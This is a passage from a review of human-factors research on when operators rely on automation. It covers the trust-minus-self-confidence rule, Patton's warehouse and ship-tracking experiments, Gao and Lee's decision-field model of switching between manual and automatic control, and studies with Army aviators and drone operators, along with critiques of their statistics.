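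In a comment on Raeth and Reising's report, Riley suggested that failures and recoveries have unequal effects when automation mainly saves effort. If a pilot can do the task by hand, a failure threatens the result, while a recovery only offers some relief from the work. The pilot will therefore be quick to switch the automation off and slow to switch it back on. Raeth and Reising say that Riley's data support this.

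De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) had people plan routes and let them choose whether to use an automatic planner. In Patton's summary, participants used the planner more the further their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, consistent with Lee and Moray's rule. They also used it more when it was more reliable. But those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it than those who planned well, much as Riley had found.

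### Larger tests

Patton ran three experiments in 2023 to test whether the rule held with more people and fewer conditions changing at once. The first used a simulated warehouse, and the analysis included about 150 undergraduates. On one side of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and the participant then had three seconds to dispatch it by clicking a button. On the other side, the participant matched package codes such as "COPQ" to one of four options. In the hard version, the letters in the options looked alike.

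The automation displayed the word "DISPATCH" over the truck in large red letters when it classified the truck as full. It made 2 errors in every 15 trials, one missed truck and one false alarm. Unlike Lee and Moray's pump controllers, it only gave advice and never dispatched a truck itself. After trying the task with and without the alerts, participants chose whether to have them for the next block, once at each level of difficulty.

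Participants who never chose the alerts trusted them less than those who chose them once or twice, but trust did not distinguish the latter two groups. Self-confidence was highest in participants who never chose the alerts, lower in those who chose them once, and lowest in those who chose them twice. The difference between trust and self-confidence ratings also distinguished all three groups.

The results do not fit the rule literally, though. On ten-point scales, participants rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on average, yet between 55 and 60 percent turned the alerts on at each level of difficulty. One explanation is that the two scales have no common unit. A 6 for "how much do you trust this?" need not mean the same as a 6 for "how confident are you?", so people need not switch exactly where the two ratings are equal. The difference between the ratings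 can still predict who is more likely to use automation.

A more serious problem is that Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after participants had made their choice and worked through the block. This order was meant to keep the questions from influencing the choice, but working with the alerts may have increased participants' trust in them, and managing without them may have increased self-confidence. Participants in the two later experiments also gave their ratings after choosing, so none of the three experiments can show that trust and self-confidence preceded the choice.

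With harder codes, participants in the warehouse task matched fewer packages (81 percent, down from 93) and dispatched fewer trucks on time (57 percent, down from 63). Neither their self-confidence nor their use of the alerts changed significantly. This is what one would expect if people decide whether to use the alerts by how well they think they are doing. However, the self-confidence question was about the trucks, while the added difficulty was in the codes.

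People who first did the task by hand chose the alerts more often than those who first did it with the alerts. Trust minus self-confidence was almost identical in the two groups, so it can't explain this result. Patton suggests that people notice the benefit of automation more easily after working without it.

### Hostile ships

In the second experiment, Patton changed the difficulty of the automated task. Fifty people each steered a ship on a screen among 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships, one of which was secretly hunting or shadowing them. They had to work out which ship it was and what it was doing. They were right 43 percent of the time with an aid that could highlight suspicious ships, and 26 percent of the time without it. They then did eight trials in which the aid was off by default but they could turn it on.

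Trust correlated with use of the aid at .25 (a later chapter gives .16), and trust minus self-confidence at .27. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and with 50 people the 95% interval around .27 runs from about −.01 to .51. Patton counts the second correlation as support for the rule. It is compatible with the rule, but its advantage over trust alone is far too small to be meaningful. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid. Accuracy without the aid was unrelated to use (r = .007), which agrees with Riley and with de Vries and colleagues.

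The third experiment used the same task with 86 people. Patton tried to change how difficult 15 ships seemed by showing one group 2 ships beforehand and the other group 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard. The results are still useful because participants chose whether to use the aid at two levels of difficulty and rated their trust and self-confidence at each.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships, same group | 28 ships | 15 ships, same group |
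|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the aid (%) | 45 | 73 | 83 | 80 |
| Trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 | 2.17 | 2.31 |

(The figures for use with 15 ships are from the first block in which participants could choose. Another table in the dissertation has 70 and 83 percent.)

In the group that saw 2 ships and then 15, trust stayed the same and self-confidence fell by nearly a point, while use of the aid rose from 45 to 73 percent. This is the best evidence in the three experiments that self-confidence affects use separately from trust, because it comes from changes within the same people. Ines showed the same pattern in reverse. In the other group, self-confidence and use of the aid were both about the same with 28 ships as with 15.

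Alternatively, people may have wanted more help with 15 ships because watching 15 is more work than watching 2, whatever they thought of their own ability. Patton's regression analyses give some support to both explanations. Self-confidence and the number of ships each predicted use when the other was in the model. Trust predicted use at first, but not significantly once the number of ships was included.

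### Whether people really compare the two

Over the whole of the third experiment, trust correlated with use at .12, self-confidence at −.28, and trust minus self-confidence at .32. The last figure is the highest, but it accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance. It also doesn't show that people compare the machine with themselves, since two separate influences would produce nearly the same number. If trust and self-confidence vary by the same amount and are unrelated to each other, the correlation of their difference with use should be

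(0.12 + 0.28) / √2 ≈ 0.28

which is close to what Patton found.

If operators truly compare trust with self-confidence, a one-point rise in trust should have the same effect as a one-point fall in self-confidence. Raeth and Reising noticed that Lee and Moray's equation assumes this, and doubted that it always holds. In Patton's regression that left out the number of ships, the coefficients were 0.39 for trust and −0.53 for self-confidence, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.14. These estimates are consistent with equal weights, but too imprecise to rule out a self-confidence effect twice as large as that of trust.

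The results of Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) fit the rule less well. Their participants did not do the task entirely by hand even when they trusted the automation less than themselves, and trust affected their reliance but self-confidence did not. Patton attributes the first result to individual differences and the second to the difference between following advice from an aid that is always present and choosing whether to turn one on. The second explanation is plausible, though the automation in all three of Patton's experiments only gave advice once it was on. The first is weaker because individual differences could explain almost any result.

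Patton also asked participants to rate their agreement with "The automation is better than me at this task" and with the reverse statement. If people decide whether to use automation by comparing themselves with it, these answers should predict use at least as well as the difference between two separate ratings. The combined answers correlated with use at .24, somewhat below the .32 for the difference.

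## A mathematical model of the switch between manual and automatic control

Gao and Lee modelled how an operator makes a single decision to take over from automation, whereas Lee and Moray's equation gives the share of the work that an operator will leave to it. In Gao and Lee's model, a fault changes the operator's belief about the machine, which changes the operator's trust and finally leads to a switch of mode. The model gives an equation for each link in the chain of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour that Lee and See had taken from social psychology.

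### How a preference builds up

The model extends decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed around 1990. In this theory, a person choosing between two options keeps imagining what might happen, and each thought slightly increases their preference for one option. An operator who pictures the automation failing leans towards manual control for a moment, while picturing their own mistakes makes them lean towards automatic control. They choose when their preference for one option reaches a threshold.

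A higher threshold makes decisions slower but better. For one pair of options, Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, calculated that raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increased the chance of choosing the better option from 58 to 69 percent and made the average decision take six times as long.

The original theory covers a single choice, but an operator chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects what the operator sees next. For example, someone who runs a pump by hand learns about their own skill, and perhaps nothing about the controller. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience and connect one decision to the next.

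### The equations

The model starts with capability, which is how well the automation, or the operator working by hand, can really do the task. In the examples here it runs from 0 to 1. Operators don't know the true capability of either, so they have a belief about each. When an operator can observe performance, the belief moves towards the truth:

Belief(n) = Belief(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [Capability(n − 1) − Belief(n − 1)]

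When the operator can't observe it, the belief moves back towards its starting value:

Belief(n) = Belief(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [Initial belief − Belief(n − 1)]

The letter n counts rounds of updating. The number b₁, which is at least 1, represents how poorly the interface shows performance. On each step, belief moves toward the latest capability by 1/b₁ of the gap between them, which is the whole gap if b₁ is 1, half if it is 2, and a tenth if it is 10. The number b₀ similarly sets how far belief returns to its initial value, so an operator with a large b₀ mostly keeps the latest belief.

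Trust follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control:

Trust(n) = (1 − s) × Trust(n − 1) + s × Belief in automation(n) + ε(n)

Self-confidence(n) = (1 − s) × Self-confidence(n − 1) + s × Belief in manual control(n) + ε(n)

The growth-decay rate, s, is the weight on new information. When s is 0, new information has no effect on the attitude, and when s is 1, the attitude equals the current belief plus random noise. The noise term, ε, has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and represents everything else that affects the attitude, such as wandering attention. Trust and self-confidence each have their own random draw.

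The operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two attitudes:

Preference(n) = Trust(n) − Self-confidence(n)

Putting the two attitude equations into this one gives a rule for how preference changes:

Preference(n) = (1 − s) × Preference(n − 1) + s × [Belief in automation(n) − Belief in manual control(n)] + noise

If the beliefs stay constant, preference therefore settles around the difference between them.

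The last part of the model is the threshold, θ. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when preference falls below −θ, and an operator in manual mode switches to automatic when it rises above θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode. A heating thermostat that turns the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21 works in much the same way. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

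### A fault, step by step

Suppose a pump controller's capability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and stays there. On each step, the operator's belief about that capability moves halfway toward its actual value (b₁ = 2). We set s to 0.2, hold self-confidence at 0.70, and leave out noise. These numbers are only illustrative.

On the first step, belief falls halfway from 0.90 to 0.50, which is 0.70. Trust becomes 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. The later steps follow in the same way:

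| Step | Belief in the automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.11 |

By the second step the operator already believes the controller is worse than manual control, but trust has inertia and doesn't drop below self-confidence until the fifth.

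Even at the fifth step, the operator switches only if the threshold is below about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.10, the operator takes over at step 8. With 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used for their data, trust would have to fall below 0.43, but in this example it can never fall below 0.50, so the operator would keep using the faulty controller indefinitely.

Noise prevents this in the full model. Preference would settle around −0.20, but random variation of the size they used would soon carry it past −0.27. (They give 0.1 as the variance of the noise, but their threshold follows from their formula only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.) Exactly when an operator switches therefore depends partly on chance, even if the operator's beliefs are accurate.

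### Automation that operators can judge only by using it

Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if information about its capability is available in both manual and automatic modes, and mode-dependent if operators can get that information only by using the automation. Radar is mode-independent because air traffic controllers can see how well it is working even when they don't act on what it shows. A photocopier's sorting function is mode-dependent because an office worker has to let it sort some pages to find out whether it does so correctly. The same distinction applies to manual control, since operators may learn how well they can run a plant by hand only while they are doing it.

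The difference matters most after a repair. Suppose the operator in the example has a threshold of 0.10 and takes over at step 8, and an engineer immediately restores the controller's capability to 0.90. The operator switches back only when trust exceeds 0.80. If the operator can watch the controller's performance while in manual mode, trust passes that level seven steps later.

If the operator can't watch the controller during manual control, the outcome depends on the initial belief. For a sceptic who began with a belief of 0.60 and came to trust the controller only by seeing it work, belief and trust both settle at 0.60 during manual control. This is well below 0.80, so the sceptic never returns to automatic mode and never learns about the repair. Noise would make this outcome less certain, because a chance rise in preference could lead the operator to try the controller again and gain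 new evidence.

By contrast, an optimist who began with a belief of 0.90 and has b₀ at 2 returns to automatic mode after seven steps whether or not anyone has repaired the controller, because in the model the belief recovers without evidence.

Gao and Lee simulated automation that operators could judge at any time and automation that they could judge only while using it. Operators used both equally until the fault ended, but then returned more slowly to the second kind. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust in a repaired pump did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, while participants in some other studies went back to automation immediately. The explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the studies may have differed in other ways. A better test would give two groups the same controller and let only one group see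 its performance while in manual mode.

### Comparison with operators' choices

The data came from a 2002 study by Katrina See, in which twenty-four people ran a simulated orange juice plant. Each four-minute trial began in automatic mode, and participants could switch modes whenever they liked. In some blocks of trials the automatic control developed faults, and in others the manual control did. In both cases, the faults grew larger as the block went on. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise.

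Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials. For each trial, they compared the percentages of real and simulated operators at each level of use, from no time in automatic mode to the whole trial. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions, which combined sound or noise with the order of the faults.

These figures show a good fit but not successful prediction, because Gao and Lee chose several of the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these same data. They also gave the model the true timing and size of every fault. Any model in which people switch from a failing mode to a working one would probably have done fairly well.

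To show what each setting does, they changed one at a time in the condition with sound and manual faults first, where the fit was 79 percent:

| Change to the model | Fit (%) |
|---|---|
| Belief matches capability after one step (b₁ = 1) | 80 |
| Operators learn almost nothing from the interface (b₁ = 100) | 35 |
| Attitudes have no inertia (s = 1) | 77 |
| Attitudes ignore new information (s = 0) | 38 |
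| No noise | 48 |
| No threshold | 6 |
| Very high threshold (0.7) | 4 |

Removing the inertia of trust and self-confidence lowered the fit by only 2 points, whereas removing the threshold left almost no fit. Participants usually spent either all of a trial or none of it in automatic mode, but simulated operators without a threshold switched back and forth within trials. The data on use therefore strongly support some resistance to switching, but provide very little support for the idea that slowly changing trust causes it. A habit of staying in the current mode, or the effort of switching, could also produce this resistance.

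The best evidence for inertia in trust and self-confidence comes from participants' ratings. With sound and manual faults first, the model's values for trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with the average ratings of six participants. With noise and manual faults first, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, largely because one participant's drastic loss of confidence when the fault began shifted the six-person average.

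The model also reproduced the nonlinear relation between preference and use that earlier experiments had found. A curve fitted to the simulated choices gives the probability of automatic control as

100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (x + 0.09))) percent

where x is trust minus self-confidence. When the two are equal, the probability is 61 percent, because the simulated operators began with a leaning towards automation. If trust is higher by 0.3, the probability is 88 percent, and if it is lower by 0.3, it is 25 percent. Near equality, a small change in trust can therefore have a large effect on use, while the same change far from equality does almost nothing. A straight-line correlation between trust and use will understate the first effect and overstate the second.

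The experiment hardly tested how beliefs about the automation drift during manual control. Because every trial began in automatic mode, Gao and Lee assumed that participants could always judge the automation, so only beliefs about manual control could drift. Adjusting the rate of drift improved the fit by 5 percent in one condition and not at all in the other three. The equations also imply that an operator who distrusts the automation may never learn that it has been repaired, but no participant had the chance to show this behaviour.

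### How people update their beliefs

The first belief equation is a version of the delta rule, a standard model of learning in which each new experience closes a fixed share of the gap between expectation and outcome. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared this rule with seven alternatives, using data from 240 students who classified ships with advice from an automated aid. After each ship, the students found out whether the aid had been right, then estimated the probability that it would be right next time. The aid's true reliability changed without warning in most conditions.

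The delta rule did quite well, but a version with two learning rates beat it in all eight conditions and was the best of all the models in seven. In this version, people keep a slow estimate and a fast one. They normally answer with the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. For example, suppose both estimates start at 0.80, with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a switching threshold of 0.31, which are close to the averages in one condition. After one error by the aid, the slow estimate is 0.78 and the fast one is 0.52, so the person answers 0.78. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.34. Their difference is now above the threshold, so the person answers 0.34.

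If trust works the same way, two failures in quick succession could make an operator take over much sooner than Gao and Lee's single rate implies. However, Strickland and colleagues measured how reliable students judged the aid to be, not how much they used it. The students also saw how the aid had done on every ship, even when they rejected its advice, so the study didn't test beliefs that operators can't check. People also varied a lot. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the share best described by a model with no learning ranged from 7 to 47 percent, depending on the condition.

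### Risk, workload and newer models

Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number is a crude description of capability, and that many systems offer more than a choice between automatic and manual control. The model also leaves out workload.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that the model also has no separate variable for risk. Risk can enter through the threshold, which Gao and Lee expect to be higher when a decision is important or dangerous. But a higher threshold makes operators slower to switch in either direction, whereas a driver who grabs the wheel at the first sign of danger is switching to manual control faster.

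Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, included both factors in a model of 16 people in a driving simulator. The drivers could turn the automation on or off. The car could complete the route without errors, but the drivers didn't know this. Construction zones made some stretches harder. At certain intersections, the drivers rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. The model gives each driver three thresholds, and the automation is on if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough, or workload is high enough.

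With thresholds fitted to each driver's whole trip, the model gave the right mode more than 80 percent of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, no rating crossed its threshold, so the model predicted the same mode throughout. Trust crossed its threshold for nine drivers, perceived risk for five and workload for one. For the seven drivers the model described best, Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted it to the first half of each trip and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four drivers and 67, 41 and 36 percent for the other three.

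A later version predicted better by updating its estimates during the drive, which matters for controllers that act on a driver's estimated trust. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) ran the experiment with 20 drivers and used the method on 15 of them. It predicted automation use 15 to 60 seconds ahead with an average score of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of model without updates scored 0.67 or 0.68. However, the updates included whether the automation was on at each second, and drivers tend to stay in their current mode. Jeevanandam and Jain didn't compare their method with the simplest forecast, that the driver won't change modes.

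## Military aviators and operators of unmanned vehicles

Most of the operators described so far looked after one process. Military crews often have several tasks at once, and handing one to automation frees their attention for the rest.

Military aviators and operators of unmanned vehicles work with two kinds of automation. One kind does a task once the operator switches it on. The US Army's Shadow drone, for example, can land itself very reliably, but *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* mentions operators who reject this feature and instead work through a complicated manual checklist, with more chances for error. The other kind only gives advice, such as the position of a suspected enemy vehicle. An operator can judge each piece of advice separately, whereas switching automation on means leaving it to act for a while, so trust could affect one of these decisions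 and not the other.

### Army aviators with four tasks

The most direct military test of whether trust predicts engaging automation is *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The participants were 17 Army aviators, who had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, they used a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other to do four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring the aircraft's systems and handling communications.

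Each task had its own automation, which the aviators could switch on or off at any time. A prompt to use it appeared when performance on a task fell below a set level. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two of the trials and 90 percent in the other two. The researchers varied reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. The software recorded how long each piece of automation was on and whether the aviator had started it unprompted or after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues call starting it after a prompt "compliance", a word other researchers use for following a machine's advice.

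Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust after the trials (p = .047). But neither kind of trust predicted how long they left the automation on (all p > .48), whether they started it themselves (p = .74 for general trust and .99 for trust after the trials), or whether they followed prompts (p = .72 and .39, respectively). Reliability made no significant difference to use.

What did make a difference was the task:

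| Task | Trials with self-started automation, out of 68 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87 |
| Tracking | 51 | 75 |
| Communications | 25 | 37 |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35 |

Ranes and colleagues point out that tracking and resource management need continuous attention. Switching on the automation for one of these tasks saves work for as long as it stays on. For a task that needs only an occasional response, switching on the automation may take nearly as much attention as it saves.

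The aviators may also have decided early on which tasks to hand over to the automation and then kept to that plan. Raeth and Reising describe a version of the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme in which the crew decided before a mission what the automation would do in each phase. Someone following such a plan would use the automation in much the same way from trial to trial, even if their trust varied.

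The trust checklist was poorly suited to explaining why aviators automated some tasks more than others. They completed it once per trial, so an aviator who always automated the tracking and never the communications gave a single score for both. That score could not predict the largest differences in use. Jieun Lee's question about the milk pump was similarly too general. A separate trust rating for each of the four tasks would have been a fairer test.

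### Prompts, workload and performance

Aviators rated their workload higher when they followed a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they did not (15.9). Ranes and colleagues believe that busy people accept help more readily, which could explain the difference. But prompts appeared only when performance was slipping, which probably happened more often when the aviators were busy. Ranes and colleagues do not report how many prompts each aviator received, so it is hard to tell whether busy aviators were more willing to accept help or were offered it more often.

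They also found that self-started use was more strongly associated with total time in automatic mode (a coefficient of 0.309) than prompted use was (0.193), and concluded that operators keep automation on for longer when they choose it themselves. This would matter to designers deciding whether to include prompts, but the evidence is weak. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 0.116 has a standard error of about 0.066 and falls just short of statistical significance. The timing of the prompts also favours self-started use, because an aviator can start the automation in the first second of a five-minute trial, whereas a prompt comes only after performance has dropped, when less time remains.

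Using the automation seemed to help. Task scores were 1.06 points higher with each additional 10 percent of time in automatic mode, or about 10.6 points higher with constant use than with none, if the relationship is linear. Because the aviators chose when to use the automation, this figure may also reflect other differences between the times they used it and the times they didn't. Use had no detectable effect on how hard the aviators felt they were working (p = .96), perhaps because they kept checking the automation after switching it on.

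The performance benefit suggests another reason why trust and reliability might not have affected whether operators used the automation. If someone handling four tasks at once would perform worse by hand than even the 70 percent automation, it makes sense to switch on either version.

### How much the null result rules out

Ranes and colleagues describe their findings as a "belief-behavior gap", but with 17 people they could easily have missed a real relation. For a simple correlation, the smallest value that reaches significance at the usual 5 percent level is

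r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 2.131 / √(2.131² + 15) ≈ .48

where n is the number of people and t is the critical value for 15 degrees of freedom. If the true correlation were .30, a study of this size would detect it about 21 percent of the time. If it were .15, the average that Patton calculated across studies, the chance would be about 9 percent. Detecting a correlation of .30 four times out of five takes about 85 people.

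This calculation fits general trust best, because each aviator reported it once. The checklist produced up to 68 scores, four from each aviator, and Ranes and colleagues used a statistical model that can account for repeated measurements. The extra scores help most if trust changed between trials, and it may have changed very little in four short trials. Ranes and colleagues report p-values for the effects of trust on use but not effect sizes, so readers can't tell from their figures how strong a relation the data can exclude.

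The result for reliability has a different weakness in that the aviators may not have noticed the change. If the automation handled ten separate events in a trial, the version that is right 70 percent of the time would get at least as many right as the 90 percent version in about one comparison out of five. The actual versions differed partly in speed and precision, and the aviators had three other tasks to attend to. Ranes and colleagues plausibly suggest that the aviators considered both versions "good enough", but they don't report whether reliability affected trust. If it didn't, the theory gives no reason to expect a change in use.

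Wilson and colleagues had already compared the same two levels of reliability at the same laboratory. In an hour-long mission, 22 drone operators searched for an important target in a busy civilian area while a system alerted them to suspected armoured personnel carriers, which they then had to confirm or rule out. The system was right 90 percent of the time for half of the operators and 70 percent of the time for the other half. The researchers wanted to develop a reliable way of changing operators' trust for later experiments.

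Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. One of them was the checklist that Ranes and colleagues later used. The effect was below 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the researchers had expected about 1.0 based on earlier studies. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. This may mean that they noticed its reliability but the full questionnaires were not sensitive enough to detect this. However, both statements come from the questionnaire that Ranes and colleagues did not use, whose overall score did not differ between the groups, and a few items out of many will often differ by chance.

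Wilson and colleagues also found that the system's reliability affected trust most among the most tired operators, many of whom had come to the laboratory after more than twelve hours on duty. This finding is tentative because the 22 participants were divided by two levels of reliability and three of fatigue, leaving fewer than four people per group on average. The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the targets that the system suggested, but published no results for this measure.

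Experienced fighter pilots distinguished reliable drones from unreliable ones in a study of drone swarms, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Comparing several drones in one swarm is probably easier than remembering how well an automatic tracker performed five minutes earlier.

### Accepting a new route for a drone

Trust did predict behaviour in a much larger study of automated advice. For *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues recruited 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. In two ten-minute sessions, the students had to guide five simulated drones between targets, identify and attack hostile targets, and keep the drones from colliding or entering hazardous areas.

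A detector looked for conflicts between the drones' paths and was right 90 percent of the time. One group of students saw each predicted conflict marked in red on the map and had to find a way round it themselves. A second group got an offer to reroute the drone, which they could accept by clicking a button. They couldn't see the conflict that had prompted the offer, and they couldn't see the new path before accepting it. A third group got both the marking and the offer, and a fourth had no help. Each group included 30 students from each country.

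The planner was always running, so the students decided whether to accept each route it offered, not whether to switch it on. Trust correlated with acceptance at .30 among students who got only the offer, but at a nonsignificant .09 among those who could also see the conflict. Chien and colleagues argue that people rely on trust when they lack information. A person who can see two drones heading for each other has a good reason to accept a new route whether or not they trust the planner.

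The two correlations are not clearly different, though the argument is appealing. The published p-values are consistent with 180 pairs of trust and acceptance values in each group, two from each of 90 students. The drop from .30 to .09 would be barely significant if all 180 pairs were independent (z = 2.04), but not if they were only as informative as 90 independent pairs (z = 1.43).

The same applies to the comparison between countries, which covers the students who got only the offer:

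| Country | Correlation of trust with acceptance | 95% interval, counting 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | .27 | −.10 to .58 |
| Taiwan | .17 | −.20 to .50 |
| Turkey | .44 | .10 to .69 |

Chien and colleagues conclude that trust strongly affected acceptance in Turkey, moderately affected it in the United States and had no effect in Taiwan. However, the intervals overlap so much that all three countries could have the same true correlation. The difference between Turkey and Taiwan is not significant even if each student's two sessions count as two people. (Patton lists these correlations as coming from 360 and 120 people, which makes them look considerably more precise than they are.)

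The averages give stronger evidence that trust was only part of the explanation. Taiwanese students who saw only the offer accepted 11.3 routes on average, significantly more than the Americans, although the two nationalities gave similar trust ratings. Before the experiment, Americans had the highest general trust in automation and Taiwanese students the second highest. In the American and Turkish groups, seeing the conflict as well as the offer raised the average number of accepted routes from 5.5 to 13.2, but trust was higher too, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of seeing the conflict.

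Chien and colleagues had predicted this from a theory of culture, which implied that Taiwanese participants would tend to accept recommendations from an authoritative source without needing to understand them. They acknowledge that the groups also differed in other ways, such as how much they used computers and what they studied (information science for the Americans, business for the others). Whatever the cause, people with similar trust in the same planner followed its advice at quite different rates.

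Workload also affected acceptance separately from trust. When the drones flew twice as fast, students accepted a larger share of the offers, but their trust did not change significantly. This supports the aviators' result on prompts, and the share of offers accepted is a better measure because more offers alone don't raise it. However, the students were accepting advice, whereas the prompts led the aviators to switch automation on.

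Most groups would have done better to accept more often. A student who accepted every offer would have prevented all collisions between drones and caused only a few unnecessary detours, because the planner made no mistakes and the detector's only errors were false alarms. Turkish students who saw only the offer accepted 22 percent of offers. The most accepting group, Taiwanese students who could also see the conflict, accepted 79 percent.

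### Telling friend from unknown

It is harder to measure whether operators follow advice when they also have their own evidence. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid firing at their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder is broken, so the soldier still has to look and decide.

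A soldier who fires after getting no answer has acted in line with the aid, but may have ignored it and fired because he or she recognised an enemy uniform. Counting how often people agree with the aid would therefore overstate how much they depend on it. The researchers tested another measure, response bias, which is how much evidence a person needs before deciding that a target is hostile.

Suppose half of all targets are hostile and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without an aid, the soldier should fire when what they see is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Now suppose the aid gets no answer, and 80 percent of targets that don't answer are hostile. The best threshold becomes

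P(friend) / P(hostile) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

so the soldier should fire even if what they see is up to four times as likely to come from a friend. If only 60 percent of such targets are hostile, the threshold should be 0.67. Someone who ignores the aid will keep the threshold at 1 in both cases. The size of the shift therefore measures dependence on the aid, even if the soldier's eyesight is so good that the aid rarely changes the final decision. (In combat, killing a friend is presumably the worse mistake, which would raise all these thresholds.)

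Patton lists three correlations between trust and reliance (.15, .11 and .21) from a 2011 paper by Wang and colleagues, each based on 25 or 26 people. All are positive, but none would be statistically significant with so few people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the largest runs from about −.20 to .55. These correlations are as consistent with no relation as with the .30 that Chien and colleagues found, so they add little to the evidence against the aviators' null result.

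### Trust as the link between reliability and behaviour

Comparing different people may also miss a relation between trust and behaviour within each person. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass looked for such a relation in 32 people who supervised a swarm of simulated drones. The swarm searched an area and recommended whether to collect each object it found. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and measured how each participant's trust and behaviour changed.

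They used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of reliability into a part that goes through trust and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form, it uses two equations:

Trust = i₁ + a × Reliability

Reliance = i₂ + c × Reliability + b × Trust

Here a is the effect of reliability on trust, b is the relation between trust and reliance when reliability stays the same, and c is the remaining effect of reliability on reliance. The two i terms are constants. The effect through trust is a × b. For example, suppose better recommendations raise trust by 2 points, and each additional point of trust is associated with a 5-percentage-point increase in acceptance. Then the effect through trust is a 10-percentage-point increase in acceptance.

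Hussein and colleagues found a significant effect of this kind and concluded that trust helps predict reliance and is more than a by-product of using the system. Like Chien and colleagues, they studied whether people followed advice. Their design was well suited to finding a link because participants experienced different levels of reliability and rated their trust in the same system whose advice they were judging.

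The analysis can't fully establish that trust caused the behaviour, because the researchers controlled reliability but not trust. A participant who works out that the swarm is usually right may accept more of its recommendations for that reason, and may also report more trust. The estimate of b would then be positive even if the feeling of trust had no effect on behaviour. In Lee and See's chain, the participant's belief would affect behaviour without going through the attitude.

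When the automation was more reliable, participants accepted more of the good recommendations but rejected fewer of the bad ones. They had become more willing to accept recommendations in general, without getting better at telling which ones were wrong.

A stronger test would change trust while keeping the automation the same. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass describe one attempt, by Andrew Clare, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*. Clare's participants worked with automation to schedule several unmanned vehicles. Beforehand, he gave some of them favourable information about the automation and others unfavourable information. A computer model had predicted that people with less trust would step in more often and so do better, because the automation needed their help. On average they did no better, and they made more errors. Clare suggested that stepping in so often had overloaded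 them. Among frequent video gamers, who could work faster, those with lowered trust performed better than those with raised trust. These results fit the idea that less trust leads to more manual intervention, but scores and errors are only indirect evidence of how often people took over.

Some evidence suggests that trust also affects whether operators of swarms engage automation. Nam and colleagues (2018) found that operators changed the swarm's degree of autonomy when their trust in it was low. The Army aviators may never have developed serious distrust, because they had only 20 minutes with automation that seemed to improve their scores.

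The aviators also risked nothing by leaving the automation on. Hussein and colleagues cite two studies, one of them with pilots using an automated flight planner, in which people relied on automation less when the risk was high, even though their trust in it had not changed. An aviator who hands over the tracking task in a laboratory might do it manually in a real aircraft, yet give the same trust rating in both.

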